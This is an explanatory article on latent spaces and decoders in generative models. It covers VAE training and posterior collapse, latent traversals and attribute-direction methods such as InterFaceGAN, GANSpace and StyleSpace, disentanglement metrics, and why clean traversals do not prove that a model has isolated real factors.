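# Latent directions in generative models and what decoders do in low-density regions

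## What are a latent space and a decoder?

Generative models produce new images, sentences or molecules that resemble their training data. Many of them start from a list of numbers, called a latent point. The latent space is the space of all such lists, and the decoder is the neural network that turns a latent point into an output. "Latent" means hidden, because the lists are not part of the training data, which might contain only photographs. The model learns how to use the numbers during training.

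A simple example is a decoder that takes two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and outputs 784 grey values, which form a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit. Because this latent space has only two coordinates, the part that matters can be mapped on a sheet of paper. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), includes such a map for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It shows the images decoded from a grid of latent points, laid out in the same order as the points.

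Such a sheet raises two questions. If the 7 leans further over as the latent point moves to the right, does that direction mean "slant" in any sense beyond the viewer's description of what happened? And what does the decoder produce at points far from every training image, where it had little or no training? Both answers depend on how the sheet was made.

### How a variational autoencoder is built

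A VAE trains the decoder together with a second network, the encoder, which maps an image x to a narrow Gaussian distribution over latent points. This distribution, written q(z|x), has a centre μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. For a particular image of a 7, the centre might be (1.5, −0.5) and the spreads (0.2, 0.3).

Next, the program adds noise by drawing two random numbers ε from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, spread 1) and computing z = μ + σε for each coordinate. If ε is (0.5, −1.0), the latent point is (1.6, −0.8). The decoder turns this point into an image. When the same 7 comes up again, the noise is different, so the point lands elsewhere in the cloud, and the decoder has to produce the same 7 from there too. Nearby latent points therefore tend to give similar images. Keeping the randomness in a separate ε also lets training calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the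 result and adjust the encoder accordingly.

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all training images:

L(x) = average of −log p(x|z) over z drawn from q(z|x) + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the reconstruction error, in which p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image x when it receives z. If the model treats pixel errors as Gaussian with spread σₓ, then −log p(x|z) equals ‖x − f(z)‖² / (2σₓ²) plus a constant, where f(z) is the decoder's output image and ‖x − f(z)‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences. The second term measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior p(z), the fixed distribution from which the finished model draws latent points to generate new digits. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z) over points drawn from q(z|x).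 It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The number β sets the weight of this term relative to the reconstruction error.

Kingma and Welling give a closed form for the divergence between a Gaussian cloud and a standard Gaussian prior, in which each coordinate contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). For the 7 above, z₁ contributes 2.25 and z₂ contributes 0.87. About half of the 2.25 comes from how far the cloud's centre is from zero and the other half from how narrow the cloud is, so the loss penalizes placing an image precisely as well as placing it far from zero.

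The two terms have opposing effects. With the reconstruction error alone, the encoder could shrink its clouds to points and scatter them without limit, since images are easier to decode when their clouds don't overlap. If training used only the KL term, every image would get the same cloud, equal to the prior. The latent point would then carry no information about the image, so a decoder trained with squared error could do no better than always draw the average of all digits. Training with both terms produces a compromise in which dissimilar digits are far enough apart to distinguish, but all of them are crowded around the origin.

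With β = 1, minimising the loss also maximises a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the trained model generates the training image x. Ideally we would maximise log p(x) itself, but that requires adding up the contribution of every latent point, which nobody can do exactly for a neural decoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) derives the identity log p(x) = −L(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ), where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of the latent points that could have produced x. The divergence cannot be negative, so −L(x) never exceeds log p(x).

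Higgins, Matthey and colleagues added the weight β later, in *β-VAE* (2017). They set it above 1, hoping for disentanglement, where each coordinate controls only one factor of variation. They used β = 250 for photographs of celebrities and β = 5 for images of chairs. Raising β often makes reconstructions worse, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes to information lost on the way through the latent space. A value of β is hard to interpret without the assumed pixel variance, σₓ². Dividing the Gaussian version of the loss by β leaves β and σₓ² only as a product, so doubling σₓ² has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

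If the KL term is weighted too heavily, a coordinate can stop carrying information about the data. The encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 in that coordinate for every image, and the decoder's output doesn't depend on it. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes some models with β = 4 that did not represent the rotation of a cube in a scene. They produced a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, which is roughly what a cube looks like averaged over its rotations. Rotation changed few pixels, so leaving it out added little to the reconstruction error.

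*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization* (Kalinin, 2026) analyses a very simple dataset with two equally common classes, each with a single prototype image, a₁ or a₂. The two classes merge in latent space once βσₓ² exceeds ‖a₁ − a₂‖²/4. This threshold is exact for that dataset but only a guide for real digits, which vary within each class.

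Collapse can also happen at β = 1, because the decoder is poor early in training and the reconstruction term gives little guidance. The encoder then drifts towards the prior and gets stuck there. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* lists two remedies. One is to raise the weight of the KL term slowly from 0 to 1. The other, "free bits", gives no reward for reducing the information in a group of coordinates below a set minimum.

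### Decoders from GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a decoder without an encoder. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) fed random latent points from a fixed prior into a decoder, called the generator, and trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish its outputs from real data. The discriminator returns the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to classify images correctly and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator misclassifies its images. In theory, training ends when the generated images follow the data distribution and the discriminator returns ½ for every image. Training never assigns a latent point to a real image of a 7, so finding one requires a search or an extra network. The generator also receives latent points from the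 same prior during and after training, unlike a VAE's decoder.

A diffusion model uses a network trained to estimate random noise of varying strength that has been added to real images. To generate an image, the model starts with an array of pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise until an image remains. If these steps add no further randomness, the initial noise determines the output and can serve as a latent point, though it has as many numbers as the array the model produces. Many diffusion models work on compressed arrays instead of pixels. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller array, the diffusion model learns to generate such arrays, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the generated array into an image. In such a system, "the latent space" can mean the space of initial noise or the space of compressed arrays, and a claim about one may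 not hold for the other.

### Three densities

It is easy to say that a latent point is "likely" or "rare" without saying under which distribution. At least three are in play.

The prior density, p(z), describes where the trained model draws its latent points, while the aggregate posterior density, q(z), describes where the encoder places the training data. The aggregate posterior is the average of the encoder's distributions for all N training images: q(z) = (1/N) Σ q(z|xᵢ). The data density is defined over 784-pixel images instead of latent points, and it describes how common each kind of image is. Nobody knows it exactly, because the training set is only a finite sample from it.

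The digit decoder shows how far the prior and the aggregate posterior can differ even when their means and variances match. Suppose the training set holds equal numbers of 0s and 1s. After encoding, with the noise included, the 0s form a Gaussian cluster around z₁ = −0.96 and the 1s form another around z₁ = +0.96, each with a standard deviation of 0.28 in z₁, while z₂ follows a standard Gaussian for both. This aggregate posterior has mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate, like the prior (for z₁, 0.96² + 0.28² = 1). Kalinin shows that an ideally trained VAE satisfies these conditions on mean and variance, and points out that they do not make the distribution Gaussian.

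The prior density is highest at the point (0, 0), where it is 0.159. The aggregate posterior density there is about 0.0016, a hundred times lower. About 16 per cent of all generated images come from the band with z₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, but only 0.3 per cent of the latent points used to train the decoder were in that band. Images decoded from it tend to be blends of the digits 0 and 1.

The KL term pulls every cloud towards the prior, but this only partly closes the gap. In Kalinin's model, which gives each class a single cloud, the average KL term is the sum of the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior and the amount of information that the latent point carries about the class. Reconstruction depends on that information, and separate clusters can carry it with little added penalty. The loss also does little to prevent the model from generating things that the encoder never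 saw. According to *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, the penalty becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an image and latent point that occur together in training, but it is small if the model gives probability to pairs that never occur.

The density of the data can differ from both latent densities. A latent point in a sparse region may still decode to an ordinary image of a 0, and Kalinin notes that a point can be likely under the prior, poorly covered by the data and still yield an image that a separate classifier labels with confidence. A class's share of the prior can also differ greatly from its share of the data. In one of Kalinin's two-class calculations, with weak regularisation, a class that makes up 5 per cent of the data gets 0.2 per cent of the prior, so the model would generate it far too rarely.

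For models with an encoder, a low-density region is a part of latent space where the aggregate posterior puts little probability. A GAN has no aggregate posterior, so its low-density regions have to be defined by another distribution, usually the prior. Kalinin notes that his map of a two-dimensional MNIST model compares the prior with the density of the cloud centres alone. Leaving out the encoder noise tends to make the gaps look emptier than they were during training.

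### Moving through latent space

A latent direction is a line along which one moves a latent point. It can be a coordinate axis, where z₁ changes and z₂ stays fixed, or any diagonal. A traversal is the series of outputs decoded at steps along one direction. Higgins and colleagues encoded an image, held all coordinates but one at the encoder's values, and moved the remaining one from −3 to 3. For the 7 at (1.5, −0.5), this would give a strip of digits decoded from (−3, −0.5), (−2, −0.5) and so on up to (3, −0.5). The prior puts 99.7 per cent of its probability for a single coordinate within this range, but the strip can still cross regions that the training data never reached.

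A straight interpolation between two fixed latent points, a and b, decodes (1 − t)a + tb for values of t from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues printed two of these for digits, one from a 1 to a 5 and the other from a 7 to a 1. In the example with two clusters, the straight path from the centre of the 0s to the centre of the 1s starts and ends in well-supported regions but has a poorly supported midpoint at (0, 0).

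The Jacobian describes the effect of a very small move. It is a table of rates, with one row for each output value and one column for each latent coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that coordinate at the chosen point. Take a toy decoder with only two pixels, whose brightnesses are A = 0.1z₁² + 0.2z₂ and B = 0.3z₁z₂. At the point (1, 2), A is 0.5, B is 0.6, and the Jacobian is:

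| | per unit of z₁ | per unit of z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| pixel A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| pixel B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

According to the table, raising z₁ by 0.1 should brighten A by 0.02 and B by 0.06; the true changes are 0.021 and 0.06. Raising z₁ by 0.1 and lowering z₂ by 0.1 brightens B by about 0.03 and leaves A almost unchanged, so a diagonal direction can isolate an effect that neither axis isolates. The table is accurate only near the point where it was computed. Raising z₁ by 1 should brighten A by 0.2, but the real change is 0.3. At (0, 2), the entry for A and z₁ is zero, and raising z₁ by 0.1 has almost no effect on A.

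The digit decoder's Jacobian has 784 rows and two columns. Each column is a picture showing which pixels brighten and which darken as one coordinate increases. If the decoder's output doesn't depend on a coordinate after posterior collapse, that coordinate's column is all zeros.

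## What changes in the output when one latent direction is moved?

Moving a latent point along one direction can leave the output unchanged, change one recognisable attribute, or change several together. The result depends on the direction and the starting point.

### Running a traversal

A traversal starts at a latent point z and moves along a unit vector n. The decoder produces an output from z + αn for several values of α, and a person or a program compares the outputs. With n = (0.6, 0.8), each unit of α adds 0.6 to z₁ and 0.8 to z₂.

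The experimenter also has to choose the range of α, and a bad choice can hide an effect. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) describes three options. The first uses the same limits for every data item, as Higgins and colleagues did with −3 to 3. The second follows the encoder's cloud for the item, from μ − cσ to μ + cσ. The third centres the range on μ but keeps its width the same for every item. For the handwritten 7 with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 in z₁, the second option with c = 3 gives a range of only 0.9 to 2.1.

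Lang and colleagues found that ranges centred on μ better revealed which coordinates carry information, because a fixed range can miss the region where the encoder places the item. But a narrow range may show only slight variants of the same 7. Step size also matters, because a coarse grid can skip a change. Lang and colleagues used 1,000 steps per traversal for most of their datasets, which is too many to print in a strip.

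### Why the starting point matters

For a small move, the Jacobian J(z) predicts the change in the output:

f(z + αn) − f(z) ≈ α · J(z)n

Here J(z)n is the sum of the Jacobian's columns, each multiplied by the matching number in n. For a coordinate axis, it is just that coordinate's column. Unless the decoder is linear, J(z) varies from point to point, so the same move has different effects in different places. The two-pixel decoder from earlier, with A = 0.1z₁² + 0.2z₂ and B = 0.3z₁z₂, gives these predictions for raising z₁ by 0.1:

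| starting point | change in pixel A | change in pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| (1, −2) | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who tried only the point (1, 2) might label z₁ "brightness", but that label would be wrong at the other three points. In a long traversal, the effects of many small moves add up, and each effect depends on the Jacobian at the point where that move starts.

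Large models behave in the same way. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2, a GAN, to generate photographs of faces. One direction added wrinkles to adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's face. Directions for makeup and lipstick had little or no effect on male faces. They also studied BigGAN, which receives a class label, such as a dog breed, along with the latent point. There, a direction that makes images bluer might suggest winter in some classes and night in others.

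### No change, one change or several

Posterior collapse is a common reason why a traversal in a VAE has no visible effect. During training, a collapsed coordinate carries only noise, and responding to that noise would raise the reconstruction error. The decoder therefore learns to ignore the coordinate, wherever the traversal starts.

Researchers can use the KL term to identify uninformative coordinates without decoding. Lang and colleagues trained a VAE with 15 latent coordinates on MNIST and computed how much each one contributed to the KL term over 1,000 images. Seven coordinates contributed about 8 each on average. The other eight contributed about 0.003, which is the value for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean 0.08 from zero. In another of their models, trained on CelebA celebrity photographs, moving an uninformative coordinate produced no visible change.

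A row of identical images from a single starting point is weaker evidence that a direction is inactive. A small change in z₁ doesn't affect the toy decoder's output at (0, 0), but it does almost everywhere else, and the wrinkle direction changes images of adults. Showing that a direction is inactive requires testing it from many starting points.

Sometimes a traversal changes one recognisable thing. In the CelebA model, one coordinate mainly turned the head from side to side. One BigGAN direction zoomed in or out in every class that Härkönen and colleagues tried.

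Moving one latent direction often changes several things at once. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also tended to put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets. They suggest that the training photographs included a lot of car marketing. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth.

Whether moving one latent direction makes one change or several depends partly on what the viewer counts. Moving a single coordinate in the MNIST model along its range produced a 2, a 3 and an 8. A viewer could describe this as a switch between three digits or as one gradual change in the curves on the left.

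### Directions from labelled examples

A single latent coordinate in a GAN usually doesn't correspond to a recognizable attribute. A standard Gaussian prior has the same shape in every direction, so rotating the latent space and adjusting the generator's first layer to match would produce exactly the same images. Nothing in training therefore favors aligning an attribute with an axis, so researchers search for useful directions afterward. They can use labels if they already know which attribute they want.

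Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) did this with their InterFaceGAN method in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a GAN that feeds the latent point only into its first layer. A separate classifier scored each face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They trained a linear classifier on the latent points of 70 per cent of these faces to separate high scores from low ones.

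A linear classifier for an attribute such as age divides latent space with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to this boundary is the latent direction for that attribute. To make a face look older, one adds a multiple of the age direction to its latent point.

On held-out faces with extreme scores, the boundaries were 95.6 per cent accurate for eyeglasses and 100 per cent accurate for pose, with the other attributes in between. On the remaining 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. Many of those faces are borderline cases, such as middle-aged people, whose labels are unreliable.

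The method can find a direction for any property that someone can label, provided that a flat boundary separates the examples reasonably well. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 defective images by hand and obtained a direction for image quality, which is a property of the image rather than the person. They used this direction to repair faulty faces.

### Removing one attribute from another

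The age direction also tended to change gender and add glasses. In a simple model, this happens because the attributes' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the score for attribute i is sᵢ = λᵢ(nᵢ · z), where nᵢ is the attribute's unit direction, nᵢ · z is the position of z along it, and λᵢ is a scale factor. Moving z by α along nᵢ then changes the score for another attribute j by αλⱼ(nᵢ · nⱼ), where nᵢ · nⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This cosine is zero when they are perpendicular.

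If z follows a standard Gaussian, the correlation between the two scores also equals nᵢ · nⱼ. This gives a check on the model, because one can measure the correlation in generated faces without using the directions. Shen and colleagues reported both numbers for PGGAN:

| pair of attributes | cosine between directions | correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
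| age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The numbers agree fairly well. The correlations probably come from the training photographs, in which older men were more likely to wear glasses.

To change age without adding glasses, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of the age direction that points along the eyeglasses direction: n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂. For a two-dimensional example with the measured cosine of 0.38, let the eyeglasses direction be n₂ = (1, 0), the age direction be n₁ = (0.38, 0.925), and both scale factors be 1. One full step along n₁ raises the age score by 1 and the eyeglasses score by 0.38.

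Subtracting 0.38 × (1, 0) from n₁ leaves (0, 0.925). Adding this new vector to the latent point doesn't change the eyeglasses score but raises the age score by only 0.925 × 0.925 = 0.86. To raise the age score by 1, the point has to move about 1.08 units along the new direction, instead of 1 unit along n₁. The closer the two original directions are, the further the point has to move. If they coincide, the subtraction leaves the zero vector, so there is no direction to move in.

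Shen and colleagues show examples in which the corrected direction ages a face and barely affects its gender. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) then measured the side effects of uncorrected edits by scoring 2,000 generated faces before and after each edit. In PGGAN, the age edit raised the age score by 0.50, the gender score (towards male) by 0.35 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.08. Adding glasses, however, raised the age score a lot. The simple model allows for this asymmetry because each attribute has its own λ.

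The model does not fit a result from StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. StyleGAN first passes the Gaussian latent point z through a small network that turns it into another list of numbers, w, and then feeds w into every layer of the generator. In W, the space of these lists, the attribute directions were already almost perpendicular, so the subtraction changed them very little. But the age edit still raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20, while raising the age score by 0.54. If the eyeglasses score depended only on the position along the eyeglasses direction, a move at right angles to that direction would not change it. Moving along one direction in W can therefore change another attribute even when the two attributes' directions are perpendicular.

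Applying an edit to only some of the generator's layers can also narrow its effect. StyleGAN has 18 layers that receive w. Shen and colleagues found that applying the gender edit to only the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all 18. Editing the last ten layers barely changed any of the five attributes.

These scores cover only the attributes that someone chose to measure. Shen and colleagues also used a face-recognition model to measure how much edits changed the person's apparent identity, from 0 (no difference) to 1. In W, smile edits scored 0.21 and gender edits scored 0.40. Moving far enough along a direction can turn the face into a different person's.

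### Directions without labels

Labels restrict the search to attributes someone thought of in advance. GANSpace instead finds the directions in which a GAN's internal numbers vary most. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues drew many latent points z, computed the corresponding lists w, and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to them. PCA finds the direction along which the lists vary most, then the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. A person then looks at the resulting traversals and names them.

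BigGAN has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the activations of the first linear layer, which are the numbers it passes to the next layer. They then used linear regression to find the direction in the original latent space that best matches each component.

GANSpace kept the first eight principal coordinates fixed in a StyleGAN2 model of cats and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. Repeating the test with eight random directions produced no such separation, so the directions found by PCA clearly reflect something about how the model organises its images. Across all the models GANSpace examined, large changes in shape and viewpoint were confined to about the first 20 components.

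However, a direction with a large spread can affect more than one attribute. The second component for faces mixed head rotation with gender, and Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying it only to the first three layers. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, later found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. They got better results with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent, whereas PCA only makes them uncorrelated.

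SeFa, the method of *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), finds latent directions from the weights of the generator's first transformation, without any generated samples. This transformation turns a latent point z into Az + b, so moving z by αn changes the result by αAn, whatever the starting point. SeFa chooses the unit directions n that make An longest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.

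For example, if A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 along (1, 1)/√2 and 1 along (1, −1)/√2. A unit step moves the result by √9 = 3 in the first direction and by √1 = 1 in the second, so SeFa would rank the first direction higher. In StyleGAN, A combines the transformations that turn the latent point into settings for each of the chosen layers. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors.

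In the local formula, A is only the first factor of the Jacobian. The later layers supply the other factors, and they can amplify or suppress a change depending on the image. A large eigenvalue therefore guarantees a large change at the start of the generator, but not in the final image.

Another approach trains the directions to have distinguishable effects. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied one such method, developed by Voynov and Babenko, to chest CT scans. They trained a GAN and a VAE on 246,016 slices from 1,010 patients. Then they trained a set of directions together with a second network, which received an image before and after a move and predicted which direction had caused the change and how far the point had moved. Directions with similar effects are hard to tell apart,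 so training makes their effects more distinct.

Eight kinds of change recurred in both models: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size and the position of the slice along the body. With 100 directions, the simpler of two prediction networks was right 93 per cent of the time for the GAN and 98 per cent for the VAE. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular made the changes more mixed. This is evidence, at least for these scans, against searching only for perpendicular directions, as PCA does.

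High accuracy shows only that the effects differ from each other, and each one could still be a mixture that nobody can name. The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, assigned the names. The training set contained slices from many heights, so a model could learn to put similar slices next to each other without representing a body in three dimensions. The direction for slice position therefore doesn't by itself show that the models captured the body's three-dimensional structure, which is what Schön and colleagues conclude from it.

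### Single style channels

In StyleGAN, single coordinates are useful again in StyleSpace, or S, the space of all the generator's style parameters. *StyleFusion* (2021) explains that each generator layer that receives w applies its own learned linear transformation to it to produce that layer's style parameters. Each parameter controls one channel, which is one of the grids of numbers that the layer processes in parallel.

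Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, examined StyleGAN2 models trained on several datasets and found S significantly more disentangled than the generator's other latent spaces. They identified many channels that each controlled a distinct visual attribute, often in a small part of the image. They found the channels for a given attribute using a trained classifier or a few example images. They also introduced Attribute Dependency, which measures how much an edit changes attributes other than its target. By this measure, editing their channels changed other attributes less than earlier methods did. *StyleMC* (2021), which edits images to match a text description, works in S because it is more disentangled.

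The architecture is a plausible explanation. The first layer can undo any rotation of the Gaussian latent space, but each style parameter applies to a particular channel. Mixing two parameters would mix two channels, which the rest of the network processes differently.

### Directions and features in diffusion models

A diffusion model runs its network many times for each image, and one can apply a direction to the initial noise, the compressed array or the activations inside the network. The methods for activations are similar to those for GANs. One records the activations for many images, finds a direction with labels or PCA, and adds a multiple of it while the model generates a new image. The effect depends on the denoising step as well as on the image. A change in an early step can alter the layout, because the later steps build on it, while a change near the end mostly affects detail.

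Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find directions in activations, and researchers use them on language models too. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed list, the d's are learned directions, called features, and the a's are the amounts of each feature in h. Training keeps most of the a's at zero for any given input. There are usually many more features than numbers in h. PCA can't return more directions than h has numbers, and it forces them to be perpendicular, so it may combine two attributes that often occur together into one component. A sparse autoencoder can give each attribute its own feature, though its loss doesn't guarantee this.

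People usually name a feature by looking at the images where it is strongly active. These images show when the feature is active, but adding it to other images may have a different effect from the one its name suggests. The only way to find out is to run a traversal along the feature and compare the outputs.

### Comparing traversals with known causes

With simulated data, researchers can compare a traversal with the quantities that produced the images. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) generated galaxy images from five known parameters: brightness, radius, two components of shear (a distortion of the galaxy's shape) and the amount of blur from the telescope. Their model, Aux-VAE, receives some of these parameters during training and reserves one latent coordinate for each. A prior ties each reserved coordinate closely to its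 parameter's value, and extra penalties discourage correlations with the other coordinates. The remaining coordinates can represent whatever else the images contain.

When the model received the radius and the two shear components, moving the three reserved coordinates changed those properties. Moving the remaining coordinates made no noticeable difference.

Ganguli and colleagues also introduced a Linear Disentanglement Score. They divide each known parameter's largest correlation with any latent coordinate by the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with all the coordinates, then average the results over the parameters. If the radius has correlations of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with three coordinates, it contributes 0.90 to the average. The table gives the scores for Aux-VAE; for IDVAE, an earlier method that also uses known parameters; and for β-VAE, which uses none. Cars3D contains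 images of cars, and dSprites contains simple shapes.

| data and parameters supplied | β-VAE | IDVAE | Aux-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| galaxies, all five | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| galaxies, radius and shear | – | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| galaxies, brightness and blur | – | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Cars3D | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| dSprites | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The comparison with β-VAE favors Aux-VAE, which receives the same parameters that are later used to compute the score. The results show that a VAE can be made to give chosen quantities their own coordinates, but not that it would learn to separate those quantities without being given them. Separate coordinates are useful to an astronomer who wants to vary only the radius.

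The score also doesn't penalize a coordinate for controlling more than one factor. If radius and brightness both correlated with z₁ and with no other coordinate, each would still contribute the maximum of 1.

Correlations describe where the encoder puts the images, so Ganguli and colleagues tested the decoder separately. They added noise to one group of coordinates at a time and measured how much 1,000 reconstructed images deteriorated. When the model had received all five parameters, noise in the unreserved coordinates made no difference. When it had received only brightness and blur, the same noise made the reconstructions much worse, so the decoder was using those coordinates for the missing information.

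### Measuring traversals without looking at them

For most real data, nobody knows the true parameters, and for a table of gene measurements there is no picture to inspect. Lang and colleagues designed a measure for these cases as part of bfVAE, a framework that combines several earlier ways of encouraging disentanglement. Starting from each of many data items, their program varies one latent coordinate at a time and computes the variance of every output value. It then averages these variances over the items to produce a table of how strongly each output responds to each coordinate.

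For small moves, each variance is roughly the square of the matching Jacobian entry times the variance of the steps. Squaring removes the sign, so a large entry in the table doesn't mean that the direction has the same effect everywhere. In the toy decoder, raising z₁ brightens pixel B when starting from (1, 2) and darkens it when starting from (1, −2), but both responses count the same.

Retraining a model can also put the same content in a different coordinate. Lang and colleagues trained each model ten times (five for CelebA), matched the coordinates with the most similar rows in the table, and averaged the results. In a model of white wines, one coordinate mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, a group that a person still has to recognise as acidity. Another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulfur dioxide.

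The Latent Space Separation Index summarises the table in a single number between 0 and 1. It is high when different coordinates affect different outputs. Suppose two outputs respond to one coordinate by 0.8 and 0.2, and to another by 0.2 and 0.8. The responses differ by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 out of a total of 2, which gives a raw separation of 0.6. The index then lowers this value if many outputs respond to no coordinate, or if one or two coordinates account for most of the response.

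Lang and colleagues tested the index on seven datasets. On two simulated tables with four and six known factors, bfVAE scored 0.891 and 0.913 and found the right number of factors. On the larger table, β-VAE had the lowest index of the six models, at 0.252, and also came last on two older measures that require knowing the true factors.

The scores for real data were much lower, at 0.081 for gene activity in tumours, 0.116 for CelebA and 0.184 for MNIST, but still higher than those of the other five models on the same data. Lang and colleagues point out that a single gene can take part in several biological processes, so its activity may rightly depend on several coordinates. Similarly, turning a head and changing the hairstyle both alter the pixels around the face, so two coordinates that each controlled one of these attributes perfectly would still overlap in the table and lower the index.

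## Does a clean traversal show that the model has isolated a real factor?

A clean traversal shows only that the output changes in one recognisable way along one line. The line may not correspond to a separate cause in the data, because another model can generate exactly the same data from coordinates that mix the causes. Further assumptions can rule out such models, but then the conclusion depends on whether those assumptions hold.

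### Mixing size and colour

Suppose a program draws apples from two numbers: s for size and c for colour, from green to red. It draws both numbers independently from a standard Gaussian. A trained decoder f reproduces these pictures perfectly, with s and c as its two latent coordinates. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new coordinates:

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The old coordinates follow from the new ones, since s = (u − v)/√2 and c = (u + v)/√2. A second decoder, g, first converts u and v to s and c, then does whatever f does. For example, an apple with s = 1 and c = 0 has u ≈ 0.71 and v ≈ −0.71. g converts these back to 1 and 0 and draws the same apple as f.

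Like s and c, u and v are independent standard Gaussians, because the density of the standard Gaussian, exp(−(s² + c²)/2)/2π, depends only on the distance from the origin, and u² + v² = s² + c². When f and g take latent points from the same prior, they therefore generate every picture with the same probability, and no number of training pictures could be evidence for one over the other.

Their traversals are different. Raising s in f makes the apple larger. Raising u by 1 in g raises size and colour by 0.71 each, so a small green apple becomes a large red one. The program that drew the pictures has no ripeness variable, and large green apples are as common in the data as large red ones, but a viewer might still call this change "ripeness" and think the traversal very clean.

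### The impossibility theorem

The argument above uses the round shape of the Gaussian, but the problem remains for any prior density with two or more independent coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for every such prior, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of latent points unchanged but make each new coordinate depend on all the old ones almost everywhere.

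For example, if the coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), then (0.76, 0.24). The new coordinates are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both of the old ones.

Suppose that a method without labels finds coordinates that match s and c exactly. The same pictures could have come from a program that used u and v, in which case those coordinates would completely mix u and v. Because the method receives only the pictures, it returns the same coordinates in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

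The theorem applies to arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. To exploit it, the method needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data. A particular VAE may therefore have isolated size and colour, but nobody can establish this from how well it fits unlabelled pictures.

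### How β-VAE and its successors performed

To see why β-VAE might encourage disentanglement without labels, it helps to split the KL term, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, do:

average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information, the amount of information the latent point carries about the image. Setting β above 1 penalises both terms more heavily. The extra penalty on the second term pushes the coordinates towards independence, because the prior's coordinates are independent, but the extra penalty on I(x; z) makes β-VAE's reconstructions poorer.

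Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on total correlation without increasing the penalty on mutual information. Total correlation is the KL divergence between q(z) and the product of its marginal distributions, and it is zero when the coordinates are independent. But u and v are just as independent as s and c, so zero total correlation doesn't distinguish size and colour from their mixtures.

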